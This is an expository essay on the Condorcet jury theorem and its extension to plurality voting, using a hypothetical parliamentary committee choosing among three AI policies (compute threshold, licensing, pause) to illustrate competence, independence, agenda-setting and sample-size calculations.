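# Plurality voting, the Condorcet jury theorem and choices among many AI policies

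## Votes as evidence about the right answer

The Condorcet jury theorem is a result in probability theory that the Marquis de Condorcet, a French philosopher and mathematician, published in 1785. It concerns groups that vote between two answers, one of them right. If each voter is more likely than not to pick the right answer, and the voters judge independently, then a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and a majority of a very large group is almost certain to be right. The theorem was mostly forgotten until the economist Duncan Black rediscovered Condorcet's work in 1958. Since then, some political philosophers have used it to argue that democracies can be good at finding correct answers as well as at treating people fairly.

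Governments often have more than two answers to choose from. Suppose a parliamentary committee of 101 members must recommend one of three policies on advanced AI that members have proposed. The first is a compute threshold, an amount of training computation above which legal duties or limits apply to an AI model. The second is licensing, a rule that a developer needs official permission before training or releasing certain models. The third is a pause, a halt to the development of AI systems above some level, for a fixed time or until certain conditions hold. Each member votes for one proposal. The compute threshold gets 44 votes, licensing 32 and the pause 25, and the chair declares the compute threshold the winner.

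Members could disagree about whether the vote is evidence of which policy is best. A member who voted for the pause might say it isn't, since 57 of the 101 members voted for something other than the winner. A colleague could answer that 44 members considered the question and chose the same proposal, which must be some evidence in its favor.

The three proposals are the options, and together they make up the menu. Under majority rule, an option needs more than half the votes to win, which here means at least 51. Under plurality rule, each voter names one option and the option with the most votes wins, even with less than half. The compute threshold won under plurality rule but would have failed under majority rule.

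### Two views of what a vote does

On the epistemic view of voting, one option is correct by a standard independent of the vote's outcome, and a vote is a judgment about which option that is. The philosopher Joshua Cohen, whose 1986 article brought the term into use, listed three elements: an independent standard of correctness, votes that express beliefs about that standard rather than personal preferences, and people who adjust their beliefs partly in light of what others believe. If the member who wanted a pause accepts this view, the third element means she should treat the split of 44, 32 and 25 as evidence and ask how much it should change her belief.

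On the procedural view there is no such standard, and the committee's choice is right if a fair procedure produced it. List and Goodin (2001), in *Epistemic Democracy*, set out both views in their pure forms and took neither side. They pointed out that with two options the disagreement hardly matters, because both sides recommend majority rule. Epistemic democrats cite Condorcet. Proceduralists often cite a theorem that Kenneth May proved in 1952: with two options, majority rule is the only rule that always yields a decision, treats all voters alike, treats both options alike and responds in the right direction when a voter changes her mind. With three or more options the two sides disagree about which rule to use, and proceduralists also disagree among themselves.

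The philosopher David Estlund's 1997 essay *Beyond Fairness and Deliberation* challenges the pure procedural view by asking why people should vote if fairness is all that matters, since a coin flip is also fair. The committee could draw one of its three proposals from a hat and still treat everyone equally. Most people would think this a terrible way to settle AI policy, probably because they believe some of the proposals are better than others and want a procedure with some tendency to pick the better ones, which is already an epistemic demand.

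Estlund rejected Jean-Jacques Rousseau's claim that when the vote goes against me, it proves that I was mistaken. He argued that a fair procedure that tends to get things right can bind the losers even when a particular result is wrong, so the member who wanted a pause may have to go along with the compute threshold without conceding that she erred. He gave two reasons for letting her keep her opinion. The first is that to defer to the majority she must believe that her colleagues are good judges, and she has no better grounds for believing that than for believing they have just made a mistake. The second is an example in which she has a deck of 1,000 cards, each bearing a moral statement, and knows that 999 of them are true. If she draws one on physician-assisted suicide, she might grant that it is almost certainly right and still not share the judgment.

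The card example is persuasive only for moral questions, as Estlund allowed, and choosing among AI policies raises both moral and factual questions. Whether a licensing office would catch a dangerous model before release is mostly a factual question. How much delay to useful products would be worth that protection is a moral question, on which she has more excuse for continuing to disagree.

The mixture raises a doubt about whether a correct option exists. Black dismissed the idea of an independent standard of correctness in elections. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), however, jury theorems can use any standard, including one that a society has constructed for itself, as long as it exists before the vote and does not depend on it. In politics, ambiguous questions are a more common problem. "Best" might mean the policy that most lowers the risk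 of catastrophe, or the one that most citizens want. If half the committee answers one question and half the other, the vote total is poor evidence about either. A chair can reduce this problem by stating the question before the ballot.

### Condorcet's two-option theorem

Suppose the committee has only two options, licensing or no licensing, and one of them is correct. The number of voters, n, is odd so that there are no ties. Condorcet's theorem requires two assumptions about the voters.

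- **Competence.** Each voter has the same probability p of voting for the correct option, and p is greater than 1/2.
- **Independence.** Given which option is correct, one voter's choice tells us nothing about another's.

The probability that a majority votes correctly is then

P(n) = Σ C(n, m) · pᵐ · (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵐ, summing over every m from (n + 1)/2 to n,

where m is the number of correct votes and C(n, m) is the number of ways of choosing m voters out of n. Condorcet drew two conclusions. P(n) rises as n grows through the odd numbers, and P(n) approaches 1 as n grows without limit. So more voters do better, and very many voters are almost never wrong.

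Three voters are enough to see the effect. With p = 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right with probability 0.648, a little better than one voter alone. List and Goodin calculated the figures for larger groups:

| Competence p | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters | 1,001 voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
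| 0.51 | 0.527 | 0.557 | 0.580 | 0.737 |
| 0.6 | 0.753 | 0.926 | 0.979 | about 1 |

With competence 0.6, a majority is right with probability 0.753 for 11 voters and 0.979 for 101. With competence 0.51, accuracy rises far more slowly as voters are added, and the majority of a thousand voters is still wrong about a quarter of the time.

If p exceeds 1/2, adding two voters to an odd-sized group makes the majority more likely to be right. The new voters can overturn the result only if a single vote separated the two sides, and in that case the existing majority is right with probability p. The probability that this majority is wrong and both new voters correct it is (1 − p)p². The probability that it is right and both new voters overturn it is p(1 − p)². The first is larger whenever p exceeds 1/2. With p = 0.6, for example, the two probabilities are 0.144 and 0.096. The second conclusion follows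 from the law of large numbers. A split of 60 to 40 is not surprising in 100 tosses of a fair coin, but in 1,000 tosses the split will probably be much nearer to even. Similarly, the share of correct votes settles towards p as the group grows, so if p is above 1/2, the share will eventually be above 1/2 too.

When each voter is more likely to be wrong than right, adding voters makes the majority less likely to be right. If each voter is right with probability 0.4, the majority is right with probability 0.247 in a group of 11 and 0.021 in a group of 101.

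Members have to be competent whichever option is correct, and an average can hide a failure to meet this condition. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Condorcet jury theorem* notes that a juror in Condorcet's setting is implicitly as likely to convict an innocent defendant as to free a guilty one. Committee members may be less balanced. Suppose each leans against licensing, so that she is right with probability 0.8 when "no licensing" is correct and only 0.4 when licensing is. If the two cases are equally likely, her average is 0.6. But the committee of 101 is nearly always right in the first case and nearly always wrong in the second, so its overall chance of being right is about 0.51, worse than if one member decided alone.

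### Shared evidence

A secret ballot keeps members from copying one another, but it does not make their votes independent in the sense the theorem requires. If all 101 members listened to the same expert witness, and the witness was wrong about how developers would respond to licensing, their errors have a common cause. If one member erred, we should expect that others did too.

We can restore independence by treating the common cause as given. Once we fix what the witness told the committee, one member's vote gives no further information about another's. But competence must then hold for each possible testimony, and it will usually fail when the testimony is misleading. Assumptions weak enough to make competence believable tend to make independence doubtful, and vice versa. The voting theorist Franz Dietrich argued in 2008 that the two are almost never justified together.

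Suppose the evidence before the committee is sound in 80 per cent of such decisions, where each member is right with probability 0.7, and misleading in the other 20 per cent, where she is right with probability 0.3. Her overall competence is 0.62. If votes were fully independent, 101 members of that quality would reach a correct majority more than 99 per cent of the time. With shared evidence, the majority is right almost exactly when the evidence is sound, about 80 per cent of the time, and adding another million members would not help. Dietrich and Kai Spiekermann proved a version of the theorem for such cases in 2013, assuming that voters tend more often to be good judges than bad ones. In their version, larger groups still do at least as well as smaller ones, as Condorcet concluded, but they do not become nearly infallible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the promise of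 near-infallibility untenable, and that seems right for a committee working from one set of hearings. A large majority for licensing would mean that the evidence pointed to licensing, so the majority would be only as trustworthy as the evidence.

### Why two options are rarely enough

The argument so far assumes two options, but the committee began with three. List and Goodin reported Estlund's complaint that there is no reason to think most important democratic decisions will come down to two options. Estlund's own wording was milder. He granted that some choices are binary, such as whether or not to raise a speed limit, but added that somebody must have selected each such pair from a much larger set. Rejecting one option also leaves many others open. A vote against licensing could be a vote for a pause, for a compute threshold or for doing nothing.

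The philosopher Gerald Gaus objected to the competence assumption because he saw no reason to think that people are generally more likely to be right than wrong. Where they are more likely to be wrong, the theorem counts equally against majority rule. List and Goodin added that this doubt is stronger with more than two options. A member choosing among three proposals could be a decent judge of AI policy and still pick the correct one only 40 per cent of the time.

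One reply is that a group can break any choice into a series of two-way votes, as Lloyd Shapley and Bernard Grofman suggested in 1984. The political scientist William Riker had already argued that "all methods can be rigged". He distrusted a series of two-way votes because somebody has to decide which pairs come up and in what order, and that decision affects which option wins.

Condorcet's own paradox of voting shows how. Suppose the committee has three blocs of members, who rank the options as follows:

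| Bloc | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34 members | Compute threshold | Licensing | Pause |
| 34 members | Licensing | Pause | Compute threshold |
| 33 members | Pause | Compute threshold | Licensing |

In two-way votes the compute threshold beats licensing by 67 to 34, licensing beats the pause by 68 to 33, and the pause beats the compute threshold by 67 to 34. A chair can therefore get whichever policy she wants by first holding a vote between the other two and then putting her choice against the winner. Her choice wins by about two to one whichever policy it is, even though the 101 voters and their opinions are the same. This is unfair, and it is a worse problem for the epistemic view, because anyone who applied Condorcet's theorem to each vote separately would be nearly certain of three claims that cannot all be true: that the compute threshold is better than licensing,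 that licensing is better than a pause, and that a pause is better than the compute threshold.

This example is a special case, since it needs three blocs of almost equal size with exactly these rankings. In an appendix on three-option votes, List proved that some slight departures from an even spread of rankings make the probability of such cycles approach zero as the electorate grows, while others make it approach one. He thought the first kind more plausible because cycles seem to be uncommon in practice.

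Rigging does not depend on cycles, however. A committee chair can quietly drop the option of a pause before the ballot. The Cato Institute's *Populist Political Choices Are Meaningless*, the economist Pierre Lemieux's review of Riker's 1982 book *Liberalism Against Populism*, gives the simple example of a primary that narrows a larger field to two. Such a primary violates the equal treatment of options, one of the reasons proceduralists value majority rule. Lemieux also describes a laboratory experiment by Charles Plott and Michael Levine, which Riker repeated, in which dividing up the issues in the right way could lead participants to vote as the agenda setter wished.

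List and Goodin responded by keeping all the options in a single vote. They proved that under plurality rule the correct option is almost certain to win a large enough vote if voters judge independently and each is more likely to choose it than any one of the others. They took the set of options as given, and remarked in a note that setting the agenda was important but outside the scope of their work.

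## The jury theorem for plurality voting

List and Goodin described each voter by a row of probabilities, one for each of the k options on the menu. She votes for option 1 with probability p₁, for option 2 with probability p₂, and so on up to pₖ. The probabilities add up to 1 because she casts exactly one vote. A member of the AI committee might vote for the compute threshold with probability 0.40, for licensing with probability 0.35 and for a pause with probability 0.25. The probabilities describe votes rather than opinions, so if she thinks a pause is best but votes for licensing because she expects the pause to lose, her vote counts as one for licensing. List and Goodin left such strategic voting aside, though they named it among the issues that must eventually be addressed for every jury theorem.

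They made five assumptions.

- **A given menu.** There are k options, and the voters take the list as they find it.
- **One correct option.** Exactly one of the k options is correct.
- **Identical voters.** Every voter has the same probabilities p₁ to pₖ.
- **Independence.** This is the same assumption as in Condorcet's theorem.
- **The competence condition.** Each voter is likelier to vote for the correct option than for any single wrong one. If option i is correct, then pᵢ is greater than pⱼ for every other option j.

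From these List, who supplied the mathematics, proved two propositions.

- **Proposition 1.** The correct option is more likely than any other option to win the plurality vote.
- **Proposition 2.** As the number of voters grows without limit, the probability that the correct option wins approaches 1.

Proposition 1 holds for a group of any size. With only two options, the competence condition reduces to Condorcet's requirement that p exceed 1/2, and Proposition 2 becomes his conclusion about very large groups. After List and Goodin posted a draft online, they learned that Archon Fung, at MIT, had sketched a similar result in 1995.

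### Why the correct option is the likeliest winner

Suppose n people vote, and consider one particular way they could fill in their ballots, with n₁ votes for option 1, n₂ for option 2 and so on. Because the votes are independent, its probability is p₁ multiplied by itself n₁ times, p₂ multiplied by itself n₂ times, and so on through the list. Many different sets of ballots give the same totals, and the number of such sets is n!/(n₁! n₂! … nₖ!). The probability of the totals is therefore

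P(n₁, …, nₖ) = n!/(n₁! n₂! … nₖ!) · p₁^n₁ · p₂^n₂ · … · pₖ^nₖ.

This is the multinomial distribution. To find the probability that an option wins, we add up this expression over every set of vote totals in which that option has more votes than any other.

Three voters each independently choose the compute threshold with probability 0.40, licensing with probability 0.35 and the pause with probability 0.25. The compute threshold gets all three votes with probability 0.40³ = 0.064 and exactly two with probability 3 × 0.40² × 0.60 = 0.288, so it wins with probability 0.352. Licensing wins with probability 0.282 and the pause with probability 0.156. With the remaining probability of 0.21, each proposal gets one vote and none wins.

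The proof of Proposition 1 avoids doing this sum for every possible case. Suppose that the compute threshold is correct, and take any result in which licensing wins, such as 32 votes for the compute threshold, 44 for licensing and 25 for the pause. Swapping the totals of the compute threshold and licensing gives 44, 32 and 25, so the compute threshold wins.

The new result is more probable than the old one by a factor of (0.40/0.35)¹², or about 5. The number of ways of arranging the ballots is the same for both, since the denominator contains the same three numbers in a different order. The pause also contributes 0.25²⁵ to both. The only difference is that 0.40³² × 0.35⁴⁴ becomes 0.40⁴⁴ × 0.35³².

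This swap pairs every licensing win with exactly one compute threshold win, and vice versa. In each pair, the compute threshold's win is more probable by a factor of (pᵢ/pⱼ)ᵃ⁻ᵇ, where a is the winner's number of votes and b is the number for the other option in the swap. This factor is above 1 because pᵢ exceeds pⱼ and a exceeds b. Summing over all the pairs shows that the compute threshold is more likely to win than licensing. The same argument applies to the pause and to any other rival on a longer menu.

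### Why a very large group almost always finds it

Proposition 2, like Condorcet's limit result, follows from the law of large numbers. If each member votes for the three proposals with probabilities 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, the vote shares approach 40, 35 and 25 per cent as the group grows.

The compute threshold is certain to win if every share falls within 2.5 percentage points of its expected value, because 2.5 points is half its expected lead over licensing. With 101 voters, its share typically varies by about 5 points, so deviations of more than 2.5 points are common. With 10,001 voters, it typically varies by about half a point, so such deviations are extremely rare.

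This reasoning works for any positive lead. List's formal proof uses the central limit theorem, by which the vote shares in a large group are approximately normally distributed around their expected values. Because the correct option's expected share is strictly larger than every rival's, all the shares can differ from their expected values by some small amount without changing the winner. As n grows, the probability that they all stay within that amount approaches 1.

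### How competence can be below one half

Each committee member in this example votes for a wrong proposal 60 per cent of the time. In a two-option vote, a committee with that error rate would almost always choose the wrong option. Majority rule would almost always fail here too, because the compute threshold would get the required 51 of the 101 votes with a probability of only about 0.021. Under plurality rule, it wins with probability 0.692.

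In a note, List and Goodin asked why Condorcet's theorem doesn't run in reverse if each voter is more likely wrong than right. They answered that a plurality winner has to beat each of its rivals separately, and the wrong votes are divided among several rivals. The 60 per cent who are expected to err would outvote those who choose the compute threshold if they all chose the same wrong proposal, but they are expected to split 35 to 25.

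With k options, each voter must choose the correct one with a probability above 1/k, because otherwise some rival would be at least as likely to get their vote. They must be right more than a third of the time with three options and more than a fifth with five. List and Goodin pointed out that any probability above 1/k is enough when errors are spread evenly over the wrong options. It may not be enough when errors are concentrated. Suppose members are still right 40 per cent of the time, but 45 per cent vote for licensing and only 15 per cent for the pause. Then licensing becomes more likely to win as the committee grows.

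Braha and de Aguiar (2025), in *Generalizing Condorcet's Jury Theorem to Social Networks*, give the limits for independent voters. As the group grows, the correct option's chance of winning approaches 1 if it has the highest probability of getting each vote, and 0 if a rival does. If the correct option is one of r options tied for the highest probability, the limit is 1/r. A large group whose members each have a 0.40 chance of choosing correctly may therefore be almost certain to succeed or almost certain to fail, depending on how the other 0.60 is divided among the rivals. Only a chance above one half guarantees a limit of 1 however the rest is divided, because no rival can then have as high a probability.

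### How quickly the probability rises

We learn little about a committee of 101 from a limit, so List and Goodin also calculated the probability of a correct result for groups of particular sizes. The table gives their figures for three, four and five options. The correct option's probability comes first in each row, and a dash means they gave no figure for that size.

| Probabilities of each vote | 11 voters | 51 voters | 101 voters | 301 voters | 1,001 voters |
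|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33 | 0.268 | 0.338 | 0.358 | 0.407 | 0.489 |
| 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 | 0.410 | 0.605 | 0.692 | 0.834 | 0.965 |
| 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20 | 0.664 | 0.937 | 0.987 | about 1 | about 1 |
| 0.26, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.24 | 0.214 | 0.266 | 0.296 | 0.361 | 0.476 |
| 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 | 0.512 | 0.770 | 0.873 | 0.980 | about 1 |
| 0.21, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.19 | 0.157 | 0.214 | 0.243 | 0.308 | – |
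| 0.30, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10 | 0.360 | 0.653 | 0.812 | 0.980 | – |

These are the probabilities that the correct option wins outright. A tie for first place counts as a failure, which makes a large difference in small groups. In the row for 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, the correct option wins an 11-person vote with probability 0.268 and each rival wins with probability 0.245, so about 24 per cent of votes end in a tie. A single voter would be right with probability 0.34, which is higher than the group's 0.268.

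The rows differ mainly in the gap in probability between the correct option and its closest rival. With probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, a committee of 101 is right about 70 per cent of the time and a group of 1,001 is right 96.5 per cent of the time. With 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, a committee of 101 is right 35.8 per cent of the time, hardly better than choosing among the three options at random.

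Adding an option can make a group more likely to choose correctly if its members' competence stays the same. If each voter is right with probability 0.51, a group of 51 is right with probability 0.557 when there are two options and 0.972 when there are three and the errors split almost evenly. But as List and Goodin noted, being right more than half the time is harder with three options than with two. A committee member who could choose correctly between licensing and no licensing 51 per cent of the time would probably do worse if a pause were added as a third option.

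*Voting with Limited Information and Many Alternatives* (Chierichetti, 2011) studies a model in which each voter receives a private signal that gives some indication of which option is best, and must turn it into a vote. One method of turning signals into votes lets plurality voting find the correct option, given enough voters. But the number of voters that any such method needs grows at least as fast as n³/ε², where n is the number of options and ε measures how far apart the closest options are.

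### How many voters are enough

We can use the multinomial model to estimate how many voters are needed in a particular case. Let X₁ be the number of votes for the correct option and X₂ the number for its closest rival, and let d = p₁ − p₂ be the gap between their probabilities. With n voters, the correct option's expected lead is nd votes.

How much the lead varies depends on three quantities. The variance of X₁ is np₁(1 − p₁), the variance of X₂ is np₂(1 − p₂), and the covariance of the two totals is −np₁p₂, which is negative because a vote for one option is a vote the other doesn't get. The variance of X₁ − X₂ is the sum of the two variances minus twice the covariance:

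np₁(1 − p₁) + np₂(1 − p₂) + 2np₁p₂ = n(p₁ + p₂ − d²).

In a large group the lead is approximately normally distributed. A normal variable is above zero with probability 95 per cent when its mean is 1.645 standard deviations above zero. So we need

nd = 1.645 × √(n(p₁ + p₂ − d²)).

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives

n = 2.71 (p₁ + p₂ − d²)/d².

With shares of 0.40 for the compute threshold and 0.35 for licensing, d is 0.05 and the formula gives 2.71 × 0.7475/0.0025, or about 810 voters. This agrees with List and Goodin's exact calculations, which give a probability of success of 0.918 at 601 voters and 0.965 at 1,001 for the same shares.

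| Correct option | Closest rival | Gap | Voters needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | about 50 |
| 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 | about 190 |
| 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.05 | about 810 |
| 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.02 | about 6,800 |
| 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.01 | about 18,000 |

The gap is squared in the denominator, so halving it roughly quadruples the number of voters needed. The sum p₁ + p₂ matters less, but it makes a given gap easier to detect between two unpopular options than between two popular ones, because fewer votes go to either option and the difference varies less by chance.

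The formula covers one rival at a time. If two rivals are tied for second place, as in the last row, the correct option could lose to either. Allowing a 2.5 per cent risk for each replaces 2.71 with 3.84 and raises the number of voters needed from about 18,000 to about 26,000. The formula also ignores ties, and it slightly underestimates the number of voters needed when groups are small.

List and Goodin concluded that even in the worst cases it takes only "city-sized electorates" to be highly confident of the right result. The formula confirms this for the narrowest gap they considered, with probabilities of 0.335, 0.3325 and 0.3325, where about 400,000 voters would be enough. That is reassuring for a referendum, but a parliamentary committee or a panel of AI experts is far too small.

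### Most likely, probable and almost certain

Proposition 1 establishes only that the correct option is the most likely winner, not that it will probably win or is almost certain to win. For example, if each voter chooses the correct option with probability 0.34 and each of two wrong options with probability 0.33, the correct option is the most likely winner in a group of any size, yet even with 1,001 voters it wins less than half the time.

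"Probably wins" means a probability above one half, and List and Goodin note that this depends on the number of voters. With voter probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, for example, 11 voters are too few and 51 are enough. Proposition 2 concerns the limit, so anyone who cites it to support the committee's choice must show that 101 voters are close enough to that limit. That depends on the gap, which nobody on the committee can observe directly.

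The committee also has to reason in reverse, from which option won to which is correct. List and Goodin claimed in another note that, by Bayesian reasoning from the first proposition, the plurality winner is more likely than any other option to be correct. That inference seems too quick, because the proposition compares different options' chances of winning when one particular option is correct, whereas the committee needs to compare the same option's chances of winning under different assumptions about which option is correct.

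These comparisons can have different results. Suppose the three proposals are initially equally likely to be correct. If the compute threshold is correct, each member votes for it with probability 0.34 and for each of the others with probability 0.33. If licensing is correct, each member votes for licensing with probability 0.46, the compute threshold with probability 0.45 and the pause with probability 0.09. The competence condition holds in both cases. But the compute threshold wins a vote of 101 members with probability 0.36 if it is correct and about 0.44 if licensing is correct, so its victory would be evidence that licensing is the better policy.

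The inference does work if members are equally good at recognising each option, so that changing which option is correct only swaps the probabilities. Suppose each member votes for the correct option with probability 0.40, for the other leading proposal with probability 0.35 and for the pause with probability 0.25. The committee's result of 44 votes for the compute threshold, 32 for licensing and 25 for the pause is then about five times as likely if the threshold is correct as if licensing is. A member who initially thought licensing ten times as likely to be correct as the threshold should still favor licensing after the vote, by two to one. Condorcet assumed that both options were equally likely to be correct at the start, and *Truth-tracking via Approval Voting* (2021) lists later work on the jury theorem that drops this assumption.

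### Voters who differ

List and Goodin assumed that all voters have the same probabilities of voting for each option. No real committee meets this assumption, since members differ in experience. One may have built AI models for a living, while another may have joined the committee last week. List and Goodin suggested that the theorem might extend to unequal voters, as it does with two options, but they did not prove this.

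Proposition 1 still holds when voters' probabilities differ, as long as each voter meets the competence condition. Suppose the compute threshold is correct, and fix the votes of everyone who chooses neither the compute threshold nor licensing. Each remaining voter chooses one of the two and is more likely than not to choose the compute threshold. The compute threshold is therefore at least as likely as licensing to reach any given number of votes. Both need the same number of votes to win, since each must beat the other and the pause.

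The proposition can fail if voters meet the condition only on average. Suppose there are two options and five voters, two of whom are always right while the other three are each right with probability 0.2. Average competence is 0.52. The majority is wrong only when all three weak voters are wrong, which happens with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, so the wrong option is more likely to win.

Proposition 2 extends to large groups of unequal voters if the correct option's probability of being chosen, averaged across voters, exceeds each rival's by at least some fixed amount d. The correct option's expected lead over a rival is then at least nd votes, while the standard deviation of the lead is at most √n. As n grows, the expected lead grows faster than the standard deviation, so the probability of a correct result approaches 1.

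Differences between voters can even help. The variance of the lead is reduced by the sum of the squares of the voters' individual gaps, and for a given average gap this sum is smallest when all the gaps are equal. A mixed electorate's lead therefore varies less than that of a uniform one with the same averages, so the estimate of 810 voters is, if anything, too high for a mixed group. *More, better or different?* (2024) similarly reports that, with two options, a mixed jury is more likely to decide correctly than a uniform one of the same size and average competence. Three voters with competence 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 are right with probability 0.800, against 0.784 for three voters at 0.7. However, this result requires an average competence that isn't too close to one half. In the example with five voters, the mixed group is right with probability 0.488, while a uniform group at 0.52 would be right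 with probability 0.537.

### Whether more voters always help

List and Goodin proved a counterpart of Condorcet's conclusion about very large groups, but not of his other conclusion, that accuracy rises steadily with group size. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says "one may conjecture" that accuracy also rises steadily under plurality rule.

The conjecture needs a rule about ties, because an odd number of voters can't tie between two options but can tie among three. If ties count as failures, adding voters doesn't always make the group more accurate. For example, if each voter picks the correct option with probability 0.40 and the other two with probabilities 0.35 and 0.25, one voter is right with probability 0.400, three voters with probability 0.352 and five with probability 0.317. If the group instead breaks ties by drawing lots among the leaders, the probabilities are 0.400,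 0.422 and 0.443, which is consistent with the conjecture but doesn't prove it. The two-option proof works because two new votes can change the result only when the sides are one vote apart. With three options, a few new votes can create, break or reverse a lead in many more ways, and no one has found an equally simple way to pair off these cases.

When voters differ in competence, adding more of them doesn't always make the group more accurate, even with two options, because the new members may be worse judges than the existing ones, as the Encyclopedia explains. Accuracy can fall with every addition, and if the newcomers' competence drops towards one half quickly enough, the group's accuracy can end up as low as one half. A committee of three AI specialists might well do better than a group made up of the same three and 98 colleagues who are barely better than chance. But if the colleagues'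 advantage over chance never falls below some fixed level, however small, a large enough group will make up the loss.

*Epistemic democracy with correlated voters* (Pivato, 2017) gives the most general result so far. It covers Condorcet's theorem as a special case and applies to many voting rules and kinds of choice besides a two-way majority vote. Voters' errors can be correlated rather than independent, and a suitably chosen rule still converges on the correct answer, provided that the average covariance between voters becomes small as the population grows.

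## The competence condition

List and Goodin's second proposition states that the correct option is almost certain to win a large plurality vote if every voter meets the competence condition. Whether the members of a committee on AI policy meet it is an empirical question. With three options, a voter can be better than random and still fail the condition, so the question isn't settled by the common argument that voters must surely be better than random.

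### Three standards

A member could count as a good judge by any of three standards. She might vote for the correct option more than half the time, or more than 1/k of the time, which is the rate she would achieve by picking one of k options at random. Or she might vote for it more often than for any single rival, which is the competence condition. These standards are equivalent with two options but not with three, as the table shows for members with different voting probabilities.

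| Correct option | Its two rivals | Above 1/2 | Above 1/3 | Above each rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | 0.30 and 0.15 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0.40 | 0.35 and 0.25 | no | yes | yes |
| 0.35 | 0.40 and 0.25 | no | yes | no |
| 0.30 | 0.45 and 0.25 | no | no | no |

How often a member needs to be right depends on where her mistakes go. Suppose she is right with probability p, and a share c of her mistakes goes to the most tempting wrong option. She then votes for that option with probability c(1 − p), so the competence condition requires p > c(1 − p), or

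p > c/(1 + c).

If she spreads her mistakes evenly over the k − 1 wrong options, c is 1/(k − 1) and she must be right more than 1/k of the time. If she always makes the same mistake, c is 1 and she must be right more than half the time. For any other pattern of mistakes, the threshold is between 1/k and 1/2.

In the third row of the table, suppose that licensing is correct and that each member votes for it with probability 0.35, for the compute threshold with 0.40 and for the pause with 0.25. About 62 per cent of her wrong votes go to the compute threshold, so she would need to be right about 38 per cent of the time for licensing to match it as her most likely vote. At 35 per cent she does better than random, but a group of such members does worse as it grows.

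| Voters | Licensing (correct) wins | Compute threshold wins |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.350 | 0.400 |
| 11 | 0.278 | 0.410 |
| 101 | about 0.26 | 0.692 |
| 1,001 | about 0.03 | 0.965 |

The last column repeats List and Goodin's figures for probabilities of 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25, because the arithmetic is the same whichever option is correct. *The persuasiveness of democratic majorities* (Goodin and Estlund, 2004) gives a similar case with four options. Each voter chooses the correct option with probability 0.30, better than the random rate of 0.25, but a large electorate still elects a rival that each voter chooses with probability 0.40.

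Computer scientists have studied the same failure in language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, because a common way to use such a model is to ask it a question many times and take its most frequent answer. *Extending Test-Time Scaling* (2025) contains a proof that this method fails in the same way, and *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) adds a limit on how slowly the chance of a right answer can fall to zero. If the correct option has probability p₁ and a rival has a higher probability p₂, the correct option wins a vote of n people with a probability below

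e^(−n(√p₂ − √p₁)²).

One way to derive this bound is to score each ballot. A vote for the correct option scores √(p₂/p₁), a vote for the rival scores √(p₁/p₂) and any other vote scores 1. If the correct option gets at least as many votes as the rival, the product of all the scores is at least 1. The average score of one ballot is 1 − p₁ − p₂ + 2√(p₁p₂), which equals 1 − (√p₂ − √p₁)². Because the ballots are independent, the average of the product is that number raised to the power n. The probability that a positive quantity reaches 1 is at most its average, so this is also a bound on the probability that the correct option ties or beats the rival. When p₁ is 0.35 and p₂ is 0.40, the bound is a weak 0.19 for 1,001 voters but less than one in ten million for 10,001.

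Goodin and Estlund report the argument that even totally uninformed people could hardly do systematically worse than random. If that is right, it nearly establishes that voters are competent in a yes-or-no vote. The argument is much weaker with three options, because a voter can then beat random choice and still fail the competence condition.

Dietrich and Spiekermann describe the other argument, that systematic incompetence corrects itself. A voter who discovers that she is usually wrong can reverse her judgments and become usually right. This works for a yes-or-no question, such as whether to adopt licensing. But if there are three policies, a member who discovers that her votes for a compute threshold are usually mistaken still has to choose between licensing and a pause.

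### Whichever option is correct

The members don't know which option is correct, so the theorem is useful to them only if they would meet the condition in every case. For three options this means checking three rows of probabilities, such as these:

| If this is correct | Votes for pause | Votes for licensing | Votes for compute threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.25 |
| Licensing | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.25 |
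| Compute threshold | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |

Members meet the condition in the first two rows and fail it in the last, where the compute threshold is correct. Perhaps licensing is familiar from medicine and aviation, and so attracts people who haven't worked out why a compute threshold would be better. A very large electorate would almost certainly choose the pause if the pause is correct, and licensing otherwise. A victory for licensing therefore doesn't show whether licensing or the compute threshold is correct. If all three proposals were equally likely to be correct beforehand, those two would still be equally likely afterwards. A victory for the pause would be nearly conclusive, because in this example the pause wins a large vote only when it is correct.

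In a committee of 101, licensing wins with a probability of about 0.95 if it is correct, 0.80 if the compute threshold is correct and 0.26 if the pause is correct. If the three policies are equally likely to be correct before the vote, a win for licensing raises the probability that it is correct from 0.33 to about 0.47. The probability that the compute threshold is correct also rises, to about 0.40.

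As in a two-option vote, an average can hide the failure. The members' average probability of a correct vote across the three rows is 0.38, above 1/3. Dietrich and Spiekermann regard this kind of asymmetry between options as normal.

Drawing on an objection of Estlund's, Dietrich and Spiekermann also suggest that voters may be especially likely to underrate a correct option when it is much more specific than another, just as you would doubt that you ate exactly 139 corn flakes this morning even if you did. For example, voters could underrate a proposal with a precise number and a list of exemptions when the alternative is a proposal for "licensing". Dietrich and Spiekermann think the objection matters only when the options differ greatly in how specific they are.

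### What vote shares reveal

Goodin and Estlund ran Condorcet's reasoning backwards to estimate voters' competence from the result of a vote. In a large vote, an option's share is close to the probability that each voter chose it. If a large electorate splits 60 to 40 on a yes-or-no question, the voters' probability of being right must therefore be about 0.60 if the majority was right, or about 0.40 if it was wrong. Which of these is true can't be determined from the vote shares alone.

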